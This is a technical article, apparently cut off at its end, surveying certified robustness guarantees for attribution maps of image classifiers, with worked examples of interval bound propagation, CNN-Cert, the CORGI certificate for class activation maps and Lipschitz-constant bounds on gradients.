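# Certified robustness of attribution methods beyond class activation maps: what has been proven for Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and others

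## What does it mean to certify an attribution map?

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the attribution map is the list of scores, one per pixel, for one image and one output class. Software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the image, so that a doctor, for example, can judge whether a prediction rests on the tumour or on a smudge in the corner. But a change to the image too small for a person to notice can alter the map substantially while the prediction stays the same. A certificate is a proof that no change to the image below a stated size can change the map by more than a stated amount.

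Researchers proved guarantees of this kind for predictions before they proved them for maps. Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, gave the first certificate for class activation maps. They listed three well-known methods that their proof did not cover: DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

### Classifiers and their maps

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. It computes the logits through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. This function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is "on" when the number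 entering its ReLU is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input.

The simplest attribution map is the gradient map, or saliency map, which is the derivative of the predicted class's logit with respect to each pixel. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant inside each piece and jumps at the borders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of attribution methods, traces the fragility of maps to that geometry. A small step across a border barely changes the logit but can change the gradient abruptly.

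Gradients can also miss features that affect the output. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network with a single ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the derivative is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Two methods address this by using a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back, layer by layer.

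Class activation maps work at a coarser scale. They sum the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by the final layer's weights, so they require a network with a particular final structure. Grad-CAM computes its weights from gradients instead, so it does not have this requirement.

### How far the maps move

The classic demonstration is *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017, published at AAAI 2019). They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for changes that would disturb the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps without changing the label. They limited how much any single pixel value could change and ran the search for 300 small steps. In one version, each step lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. In another, each step moved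 the map's centre of mass across the image.

Randomly shifting every pixel value up or down by 8 was enough to replace, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for each of the three methods. Perturbations found by deliberate search changed the maps far more, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack. In one photograph of a trailer truck, a targeted search moved the highlighted region from the truck to a cloud above it, while the predicted label remained "trailer truck".

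Part of their explanation is that images have many pixels. To first order, a change δ to the input changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of the logit's second derivatives. For the simplest nonlinear model, S = g(w·x), the relative change in every score is (w·δ)g″/g′. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels if the Euclidean length of w stays fixed. (In this model all the scores change by the same factor, so their ranking survives. Reordering the pixels takes a deeper network.)

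Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient map at the altered image is correct, and that the map changes because the network's gradient changes so fast. A certificate for a gradient map is therefore mostly a statement about the network.

The problem persists in current methods. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, attacked ten attribution methods on eight networks and three sets of medical images, using 100 images per method. They kept the prediction fixed and changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range. They compared the maps from before and after the attack with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. On skin-lesion images and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the index fell to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients, 0.47 for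 DeepLIFT and 0.53 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient map over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.62. But AttnLRP, a method for transformer networks, scored 0.95 on the same images with a vision transformer, and 1.00 on retinal scans.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a benchmark of attribution maps for detectors of AI-generated images, mild random noise reordered pixel importance almost arbitrarily for Integrated Gradients and two relatives of Grad-CAM. The benchmark also included constant maps, which ignore the image, as controls. These were perfectly stable, so stability alone does not show that a map is informative.

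### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The score of 1.00 for AttnLRP means that one search procedure, run for 100 steps per image, found no damaging change, but another procedure might find one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of this problem for predictions in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran a strong attack on an image of a handwritten eight, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limits then found a version that the network classified as a two. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, raise the same concern about explanations, because most defences target existing attacks and attackers on predictions have learned to get around such defences.

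Each image has a true safe radius, the largest perturbation radius within which the map keeps the property of interest. A successful attack of size 0.002 shows that this radius is below 0.002, while a certificate at 0.0009 shows that it is at least 0.0009. A failed attack does not bound the radius.

Those two figures come from a "no entry" sign that Gu and colleagues tested. They proved that the 15 highest positions in its class activation map stay the same for any change up to 0.0009 in each pixel value. An attack at 0.002 displaced one of the 15, and an attack at 0.07 left only three. Across 200 traffic signs of two kinds, after they excluded nine images with a gap of more than twentyfold, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified radius. We can't tell from the two numbers alone how much of that gap comes from a weak proof and how much from a weak attack.

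*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it also finds every true case. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness for predictions, notes that complete verification is NP-complete, so it does not scale to networks of common size. Most certificates are therefore sound but not complete. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify a property, either the property is false or the bound is too loose to prove it. In the worst case the bound is vacuous, like the statement that the cosine of an angle is at least −1, which is true but rules nothing out.

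### Interval bound propagation on two neurons

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It pushes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity through the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval separately. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

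A small example network has two inputs and two neurons, h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂. One class has the logit f = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), and a rival class has a constant logit of 1.5. The input is (0.5, 0.8), and each coordinate may change by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | At the input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| h₁ | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
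| h₂ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| logit f | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| derivative of f in x₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| derivative of f in x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The logit never drops below 1.8 and the rival stays at 1.5, so the prediction is certified. The limits are sound but a little loose, because the logit actually ranges from 1.9 to 2.7. The calculation allows for both neurons reaching their upper limits at once, but no input makes that happen, because h₁ is largest when x₂ is high and h₂ is largest when x₂ is low.

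Bounding the gradient map takes a second, backward pass. A ReLU has derivative 1 when its neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The first neuron is on throughout the radius. The second is unstable, meaning its input can be positive or negative within the radius, so the method can only bound its derivative s between 0 and 1. The derivative of f is 1 + 2s in x₁ and 2 − s in x₂, which gives the intervals in the last two rows of the table. At the original input the gradient map is (3, 1), so x₁ ranks first. But the two intervals overlap, so the method cannot prove that x₁ stays first.

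The refusal is justified here because at the input (0.4, 0.9) the second neuron is off and the map is (1, 2), which ranks x₂ first. The logit falls only from 2.3 to 2.2, so the prediction can have a valid certificate even when the explanation is broken. At a radius of 0.05 no neuron is unstable and the map is (3, 1) everywhere, so it can be certified. This works for radii up to just under 0.067, where h₂ can first reach zero.

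Gu and colleagues found that their certified radii for maps were almost always smaller than the radii for predictions on the same images. But a stable map does not imply a stable prediction. A purely linear network has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient map never changes, even when its prediction flips. Anyone who wants both guarantees has to prove both and use the smaller radius.

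### What two certificates may not have in common

Two papers can each report a certificate with a radius of 0.5 and have proven very different things, partly because they may measure the radius differently. An ℓ∞ radius limits the largest change to any single number in the input, while an ℓ2 radius limits the Euclidean length of all the changes together. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing every one of them by 2/255, as in the medical attack above, is tiny in ℓ∞ terms but has a Euclidean length of about 3.04. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers a change of 2/255 in at most 4,064 of the numbers, under 3% of the image. It also covers a change of 0.5 in one number, which an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 excludes.

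Certificates also differ in the property they preserve. Gu and colleagues prove that the set of top-k pixels stays the same, though their order may change. Wicker and colleagues compute an interval for the gradient at each input feature, as in the table, and use the intervals to check whether any reachable map is too far from the original. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) proves that the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed maps stays above a threshold. Cosine similarity treats the maps as vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Wang and Kong chose it partly because Kendall's rank correlation, the more common measure, compares the full ordering of the pixels and has no usable derivative.

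The choice of similarity measure matters even with two inputs. The maps (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.71 but disagree about which input comes first. The intervals in the table certify a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 but do not certify the top input. Whether that guarantee is useful depends on what the reader wants to learn from the map. Repetto and colleagues note that there is no universally established measure, and the ones they use disagree. Under attack, the plain gradient map on the skin images kept a structural similarity of only 0.29 but scored 0.75 on a measure that compares neighbourhoods instead of single pixels.

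A third difference is which map the proof covers. The original map is the method's own output at the input, while a smoothed map is the average of its outputs over many noisy copies of the input. In the small network, averaging over uniform noise of up to 0.1 per coordinate turns (3, 1) into roughly (2.88, 1.06) at the original input, and (1, 2) into (1.50, 1.75) at the attacked one. The top input still changes, but the jump is about a third smaller. The average changes more gradually with the input than the original map does, which is why smoothing makes proofs possible for networks far too large for intervals. However, the guarantee covers only the average, and the original map can jump as before.

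In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) first sparsify each attribution map by setting the highest-scoring pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. After smoothing, they certify which individual pixels stay important or unimportant, and abstain on the others.

Proofs also differ in strength. Interval methods are deterministic, so if the calculation succeeds, the property holds for every input within the radius. Anani and colleagues use an average over infinitely many noisy copies, which they have to estimate from samples, so their certificates hold with a stated confidence. Li and colleagues give 99.9% as a typical confidence level for such probabilistic methods.

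Even a deterministic proof is about an idealised network that computes in exact arithmetic. Real hardware rounds, and the result depends on the order of operations. In single precision, for example, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but differently under a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tried gave wrong results on these networks. Their work concerned predictions, but a proof about an attribution map in exact arithmetic has the same gap.

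## What was proven for class activation maps, and why does the proof stop there?

A class activation map is almost a by-product of the prediction, which is why Gu and colleagues could certify it with tools that researchers had built for predictions. In the networks that the method covers, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to one number, and a single linear layer turns those numbers into logits. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method. They write f_k(x, y) for the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and w_k^c for the weight that connects feature map k to class c. The map for class c is

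$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y).$$

In their notation, pooling sums each feature map over all positions (averaging would only rescale the result). If the final layer has no constant term, the logit for class c is therefore the sum of M_c over all positions.

Most networks of the time did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, three well-known image classifiers, with pooling and one linear layer, and trained the networks further. This lowered classification performance by 1–2% in most cases. The resulting maps are coarse. The modified VGGnet produces a grid of 14 by 14 scores, which software stretches to the size of the image.

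### Bounding the feature maps

For a given perturbation radius δ, Gu and colleagues' algorithm, CORGI, first uses CNN-Cert to find a lower limit l_k and an upper limit u_k for every value in the last feature maps. CNN-Cert (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) is a verifier for the predictions of convolutional networks.

CNN-Cert is usually tighter than interval bound propagation because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input, where an interval keeps only two numbers. It traps every nonlinear function between two straight lines. For an unstable ReLU whose input y lies between l and u, the upper line runs from 0 at y = l to u at y = u. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With lines in place of the ReLUs, every layer is linear, and CNN-Cert can substitute one layer into the next until it has limits in terms of the input itself:

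$$A_L\cdot x + B_L \;\le\; \Phi(x) \;\le\; A_U\cdot x + B_U.$$

If each input value may change by up to δ, the right-hand side is at most its value at the original input plus δ times the sum of the absolute entries of A_U. The left-hand side is bounded from below in the same way. Each pair of lines depends on the limits l and u for its neuron, so CNN-Cert first computes these limits, layer by layer, with the same procedure.

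The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the gain. Its logit is f = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the input is (0.5, 0.8), and δ is 0.1. The first neuron is always on. The input to the second, h₂, lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so its upper line is (5/6)(h₂ + 0.1), and a lower line of slope 1 is h₂ itself. Substituting these gives

$$3x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; f \;\le\; 2.67x_1 + 1.17x_2 + 0.08,$$

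which puts f between 1.9 and 2.73. Interval bound propagation gave 1.8 to 2.9, and the true range is 1.9 to 2.7.

### From feature maps to a certificate

The class weights are fixed numbers, some positive and some negative. A score in the map is lowest when every feature with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every feature with a negative weight sits at its upper limit. So each position has the lower limit

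$$L = \sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, l_k + \sum_{w_k<0} w_k\, u_k,$$

and swapping l and u gives the upper limit U. The main theorem of Gu and colleagues follows directly. If the smallest L among the top k positions is at least as large as the largest U among all the others, then the same k positions stay on top for every image within δ.

Suppose a class activation map has four positions and two feature maps with weights 2 and −1, and k = 2. Suppose also that the verifier bounds every feature value to within 0.2 at a small radius, but only to within 0.5 at a larger one.

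| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Score | Limits at the small radius | Limits at the larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 to 6.1 | 4.0 to 7.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | −0.7 to 2.3 |

At the small radius, B never falls below 3.4 and C never rises above 2.6, so A and B provably remain the top two. At the larger radius, B might fall to 2.5 and C might rise to 3.5, so CORGI issues no certificate.

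That refusal may be too cautious. Suppose every perturbation moves the two features at a position up or down together by the same amount t. The score then changes by 2t − t = t, which is at most 0.5, so B stays above C. CORGI's bound does not capture this because it combines the worst case for each feature separately, which discards the dependence on the input that CNN-Cert had kept. A tighter variant would treat the difference between two scores as one more linear layer and bound it directly. For the top 15 positions of a 24-by-24 map, this would require bounding 15 × 561 = 8,415 differences.

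The weights in these formulas belong to the class that the network predicted for the original image. If a perturbation changes the prediction, software that draws the map for the predicted class will switch to another set of weights, and the certificate does not cover the new map. Because the scores in each map add up to that class's logit, a perturbation that flips the prediction from one class to another must change the two classes' maps by a combined absolute total of at least the original gap between their logits. That change can fall entirely on the new class's map. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) shows attacks on an example image that flipped the prediction and changed the true class's map only a little, while the other class's map changed a great deal. Keeping both maps steady at once was much harder.

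### Searching for the largest radius

The theorem tests one radius at a time, so CORGI looks for the largest radius that passes by repeatedly halving an interval. The interval initially runs from 0, where the test always passes, to 1. In the correct version, a midpoint that passes becomes the new lower end and one that fails becomes the new upper end. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the lower end, which is the largest radius that has passed. For a sign whose true cut-off is 0.0009, the midpoints 0.5, 0.25 and so on fail down to 1/1024. Then 1/2048 passes, and the interval closes in on 0.0009.

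The algorithm that Gu and colleagues printed updates the two ends of the search interval the wrong way round and returns the upper end. If the test fails at 0.5, every later midpoint is larger and fails too, so the algorithm returns 1, which would certify practically any change to the image. If the test passes at 0.5, every later midpoint is smaller and passes, so the answer shrinks towards 0. In the text just before the algorithm, Gu and colleagues correctly observe that the limits widen as δ grows, but conclude that a radius that passes guarantees all larger ones, when it guarantees all smaller ones. Their 2020 NeurIPS workshop version contains the same mistake, although Boopathy and colleagues had correctly described the search for predictions, which increases the radius if the test passes and decreases it otherwise.

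The theorem is unaffected, and the experiments probably are too. The published radius is 0.0009 for a sign that an attack of size 0.002 can disturb, whereas the printed version would have returned 1.

### Two further theorems

When two scores near the cut-off are almost equal, a swap between them hardly matters to someone looking at the heatmap. Gu and colleagues therefore prove a relaxed theorem, which guarantees only that the original top k positions stay within the top k₂, for some larger k₂. The guarantee holds if the smallest lower limit in the top k exceeds the (k₂ − k + 1)-th largest upper limit outside it, because then at most k₂ − k outsiders can overtake any of the original top k. In the four-position map at the larger radius, with k₂ = 3, the upper limit to compare is D's, which is 2.3. B never falls below 2.5, so A and B provably stay in the top three, even though CORGI could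 not show that they stay in the top two.

On one image, raising k₂ slightly above k enlarged the certified radius considerably, and the gains then levelled off. One likely reason is that the first few outsiders have clearly higher upper limits than the rest, whose limits lie close together, so ignoring those few helps most.

The other theorem uses the gap between a position in the top k and one outside it, instead of separate limits for each position. It also needs the gap's local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the gap can change within a region around the image. Dividing the gap by this rate gives a safe radius for that pair, and the smallest such radius over all pairs certifies the top k. The result holds only inside the region where the rate applies. In the four-position map, the smallest gap is 2.0, between B and C. If no gap can change by more than 100 per unit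 of pixel change, the certified radius is 0.02.

Gu and colleagues expected this theorem to beat CORGI wherever good estimates of the constant are available, but they did not test it because the estimators they knew of were either very loose or very slow. For a ReLU network, the constant depends on how large the gradient can get within the region, so using the theorem to bound the map requires bounding a gradient.

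### The test on traffic signs

The network in the experiments was small, with four convolutional layers of 8, 8, 16 and 16 filters, one max-pooling step that halved the resolution, then global average pooling and a linear layer. Gu and colleagues trained it on 48-by-48-pixel images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. The network classified about 92% of the test images correctly, and its maps had 24 by 24 positions.

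The certified radius of 0.0009 for the sample "no entry" sign, with k = 15, is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the starting interval of the search suggests, the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.0039 apart, more than four times the certified radius, so no other 8-bit image of the sign lies within it. The guarantee matters only for values between those levels, which software can produce when it resizes or otherwise processes an image before passing it to the network. But the network is also fragile here, since the successful attack of 0.002 was only about half the distance between levels.

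The roughly fivefold gap between attack and certificate was measured on 100 images of each of two signs, with an attack adapted from Ghorbani and colleagues. The median ratio was 4.7 for "priority road" and 5.0 for "no entry". Gu and colleagues excluded nine images, eight of them "no entry" signs, and describe their attack radii as abnormally large, which suggests that the attack had failed to find a small change that worked. Excluding them has little effect on the medians, because adding eight large values to 92 others moves the middle of the list by only four places. It would affect an average much more, and the paper's introduction calls the factor of 4–5 an average. Tests on five more kinds of sign gave similar distributions.

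CNN-Cert's results on predictions suggest that such gaps come mostly from looseness in the proof. One of the networks Boopathy and colleagues tested, with two layers of 20 neurons each, was small enough for an exact method, which gave an average safe radius of 0.0830. The attack found changes of 0.0871, only 5% larger, while CNN-Cert certified 0.0371, less than half the true value, so nearly all of the gap there came from the proof. Max-pooling seems to make the proof looser. On a small network for handwritten digits, CNN-Cert certified a radius of 0.0120 with pooling layers and 0.0273 without them, although the attack needed a larger change on the network with pooling. CORGI's network also has a pooling layer.

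The gap also grows as networks get larger. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, CNN-Cert certified an average radius of 0.0003, while the attack needed 0.4773. Each computation took about an hour and a half. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CORGI performs well only on small networks. Even on theirs it needed about a minute per image, and they note that self-driving cars use larger networks and higher-resolution images.

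They also varied k from 1 to 50 and found that both the certified radius and the attack radius rose with the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores. In the four-position map, that gap is 1.5 for k = 1, 2.0 for k = 2 and 1.2 for k = 3, so the top two positions are the easiest set to certify. Someone who wants a stable highlighted region can therefore choose a k with a large drop in score after the k-th position, though the best k will differ from image to image.

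Verifiers have improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN took first place. It uses the same kind of linear bounds as CNN-Cert but adjusts their slopes to tighten the result. It also splits the problem into cases, such as an unstable neuron being on or off, and bounds each separately. The competition's benchmarks include VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, and networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, on images that plain linear bounds had failed to verify.

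The top-k condition has the form that such tools accept, although these benchmarks do not cover attribution maps. An engineer could cut the network off after its last convolutional layer, add a layer that multiplies the feature maps by the class weights, and use the verifier to check whether any of the 8,415 differences can become negative. CORGI's theorem would not need to change. How far this would extend the certified radius on a large network would have to be tested, since inclusion in the benchmarks does not mean that the tools solve every case.

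### Why the other methods need a different proof

Gu and colleagues end by saying that they have "not yet addressed certifiable robustness for other interpretability methods past CAM". They add that certificates for other methods would also cover more kinds of network.

The proof depends on two properties of the class activation map. The map comes from a single forward pass, so limits on the network's ordinary activations are enough. Its weights do not change with the input, so their signs are known and the formula for L applies. Grad-CAM also uses feature maps, but takes its weights from gradients, which in general change with the image. (On a network with the ending that class activation mapping requires, those weights are the class weights up to a constant factor, and the certificate carries over.) If the weight on the second feature map in the example could be anywhere from −1.2 to 0.2,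 its sign would be unknown, and it would be unclear which limit of that feature gives the lowest score. A certificate would first need a proven range for the weight. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also work backwards through the network.

Limits are much harder to get for a backward pass, because a ReLU's derivative jumps at zero, while its output changes only gradually there. In the two-neuron network at a radius of 0.07, the second neuron's input ranges from −0.01 to 0.41, so it barely crosses zero. The straight lines that bound the ReLU are never more than 0.01 from its true output, so the limits on the logit are almost exact. But the neuron's derivative can still be 0 or 1, so the gradient in x₁ can still be 1 or 3, as at a radius of 0.1.

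## Can a network's gradient be bounded over a whole region of inputs?

It can, but the known methods either cover a tiny region exactly or cover a larger one with limits too wide to be useful, unless the network has had special training. Both problems come from the jump in the ReLU's derivative. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_M and output weights c, the chain rule gives the gradient of a logit as

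$$\nabla f(x) = W_1^\top D_1(x)\,W_2^\top D_2(x)\cdots W_M^\top D_M(x)\,c,$$

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The weights are fixed, so the gradient depends on the input only through which neurons are on. Bounding it over a region means bounding it over every pattern of on and off neurons that occurs there.

### What intervals lose on the way back

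An unstable neuron contributes a slope between 0 and 1 to this product, and interval arithmetic lets these slopes vary independently. For example, suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is computed by two separate neurons that receive the same input, with x between −0.1 and 0.1. The output is always 0, and so is the gradient. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a slope in [0, 1] and therefore bounds the gradient by [−1, 1], because it does not account for both neurons switching at the same input value.

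Neurons in real networks also share inputs, and the interval becomes looser as their number grows. Suppose 100 unstable neurons feed one gradient entry. When on, half of them add 0.1 and half subtract 0.1, so the interval for the entry runs from −5 to 5. If the neurons switched independently with even odds, the entry would typically land within about 0.5 of zero. An attacker could reach 5 only by switching on all the positive neurons and none of the negative ones, which may be impossible with a small change to a single image.

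Checking every pattern separately would remove the slack, but 20 unstable neurons already allow about a million patterns.

Software can also compute the wrong gradient at the jump itself, where a ReLU's input is zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, write the function that returns its own input as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the ReLU's derivative to 0 at zero, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost no ReLU network has such errors, provided that the derivative at zero is treated as the whole range from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen weights would give an exception with probability zero.

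### The radius within which nothing changes

One way around the problem is to stay so close to the input that no neuron switches. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, worked out exactly how far that is. Until the first neuron switches, every neuron's input z is a linear function of the image, including in the deep layers. Each neuron therefore switches on a flat surface in the space of images, and the Euclidean distance to that surface is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient. The safe radius is the smallest of these distances:

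$$\hat\epsilon = \min_{\text{all neurons}} \frac{|z|}{\lVert \nabla z\rVert_2}.$$

In the two-neuron network, the neurons' inputs at (0.5, 0.8) are 2.1 and 0.2, and the gradient of each has length √5. Dividing each input by √5 gives the distance to the point where that neuron switches, 0.94 for the first and 0.089 for the second, so the gradient map is certified for any change shorter than 0.089. For ℓ∞ changes, the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient replaces its length. The bound is then 0.2/3, the same 0.067 at which the second neuron first becomes unstable.

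The radius is the exact distance to the nearest change in the pattern of active neurons, but the gradient can stay constant beyond it. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) at x = 0.01, the formula gives a radius of 0.01, although the gradient is zero everywhere.

The larger problem is that the radius depends on the smallest distance, so a single neuron near its switching point makes it small. A network with more neurons is more likely to have one. If the distances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of 1,000 would average about 0.001. Lee and colleagues measured the radius for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on a four-layer network with 98% accuracy. The median was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. Changing a single pixel by one 8-bit level, about 0.0039, is more than six times the median radius. Each of the 10,000 images lay in a different linear piece of the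 network.

They then trained networks to have larger pieces by penalizing neurons with large gradients or inputs close to zero. The median radius rose to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. In the second network, the test digits fell into 8,523 pieces, some of which held both 1s and 7s. A 1 and a 7 in the same piece get the same gradient map for any given class, so the map is stable but less informative.

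Computing the radius requires the gradient of every neuron. Lee and colleagues get these gradients by passing one image per input dimension through a linear copy of the network. This takes little compute for the 784 pixels of a digit, but a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values. For an 18-layer ResNet on photographs of that size, they searched for gradient changes instead of computing the certificate. The median of the largest changes they found was about 6% smaller after the special training.

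### How hard is the exact answer?

Beyond the first switch, a certificate has to bound how far the gradient can move. A closely related quantity is the local Lipschitz constant of the network's output. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this constant equals the largest size the gradient reaches in the region, even though the gradient jumps. How the gradient's size is measured depends on how the input change is measured. If the input change is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the constant is the largest single gradient entry, ignoring sign, which is the highest score that the gradient map could give any pixel for any image in the region.

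Earlier researchers had shown that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean changes. Jordan and Dimakis show that approximating it is also hard. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Every fast method for bounding a gradient map must then be extremely loose on some networks. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier.

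To find out how much easier, Jordan and Dimakis built an exact method, LipMIP. They write the forward and backward passes as one optimisation problem, with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, and solve it with a standard solver. They ran it on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that tells the digits 1 and 7 apart, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. They also ran it on a second network, using synthetic data and a much larger region.

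| Method | Time on the digit network | Error, digit network | Error, synthetic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipLP (LipMIP with each variable free between 0 and 1) | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip (limits passed back through the layers) | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite programming) | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product of the layers' own constants | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |
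| Largest gradient among random inputs | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |

The fast bounds are usable on the digit network, where FastLip exceeds the exact value by less than two thirds. But this network has only 60 hidden neurons, and computing the exact value still took over a minute on average. LipSDP is the worst of the three more sophisticated bounds on one network and by far the best on the other, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another. The random search in the last row underestimates the exact value by about a third or more. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still reports both hardness results and describes LipMIP as an exact method for ReLU networks.

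A Lipschitz constant does not certify an attribution map, because a gradient can be large without changing across the region. The same program could maximise the difference between two gradient entries instead of the gradient's size. Doing this for every pair with one pixel in the top k and one outside it would certify the top k, as in Gu and colleagues' theorem. This looks feasible for a network of 60 neurons, though an image of 784 pixels with k = 15 has 11,535 such pairs.

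### Intervals through both passes

Wicker and colleagues gave up exactness for speed by propagating intervals forward and then backward through the network, much as in the table for the two-neuron network. This takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. Their method also covers changes to the network's weights, each of which may vary by a stated percentage. This matters because an attacker with access to a model can alter it so that its predictions stay accurate but its explanations are wrong.

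When the weights vary as well as the activations, both factors in a matrix product are intervals. Write A as a centre A_μ plus or minus a half-width A_r, and B likewise. Multiplying out the brackets gives their main lemma, which says that every possible product AB lies within

$$A_\mu B_\mu \;\pm\; \big(|A_\mu|\,B_r + A_r\,|B_\mu| + A_r B_r\big).$$

This bound can be loose even when neither interval is centred on zero, although Wicker and colleagues describe it as exact unless one interval is centred on zero and the other is not. For the single numbers A in [0, 1] and B in [1, 3], the formula gives −1 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 3. The lower limit is off by twice the product of the half-widths. Such cases arise often because [0, 1] is the interval for the slope of an unstable neuron.

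A tighter rule is available where the backward pass multiplies the gradient so far, with limits d^L and d^U, by a layer's own derivative, with limits δ^L and δ^U. The extremes of such a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so it is enough to compare four numbers:

$$\text{lower} = \min\{d^L\delta^L,\; d^L\delta^U,\; d^U\delta^L,\; d^U\delta^U\},\qquad \text{upper} = \max\{d^L\delta^L,\; d^L\delta^U,\; d^U\delta^L,\; d^U\delta^U\}.$$

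The published recursion swaps these, using the maximum for the lower limit and the minimum for the upper. For the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 3], that would give a lower limit of 3 and an upper limit of 0. The sentence after the recursion correctly states what the limits should satisfy, so the swap is probably only a typesetting mistake. One of the four products the paper lists is also wrong, because it multiplies the two ends of the same interval.

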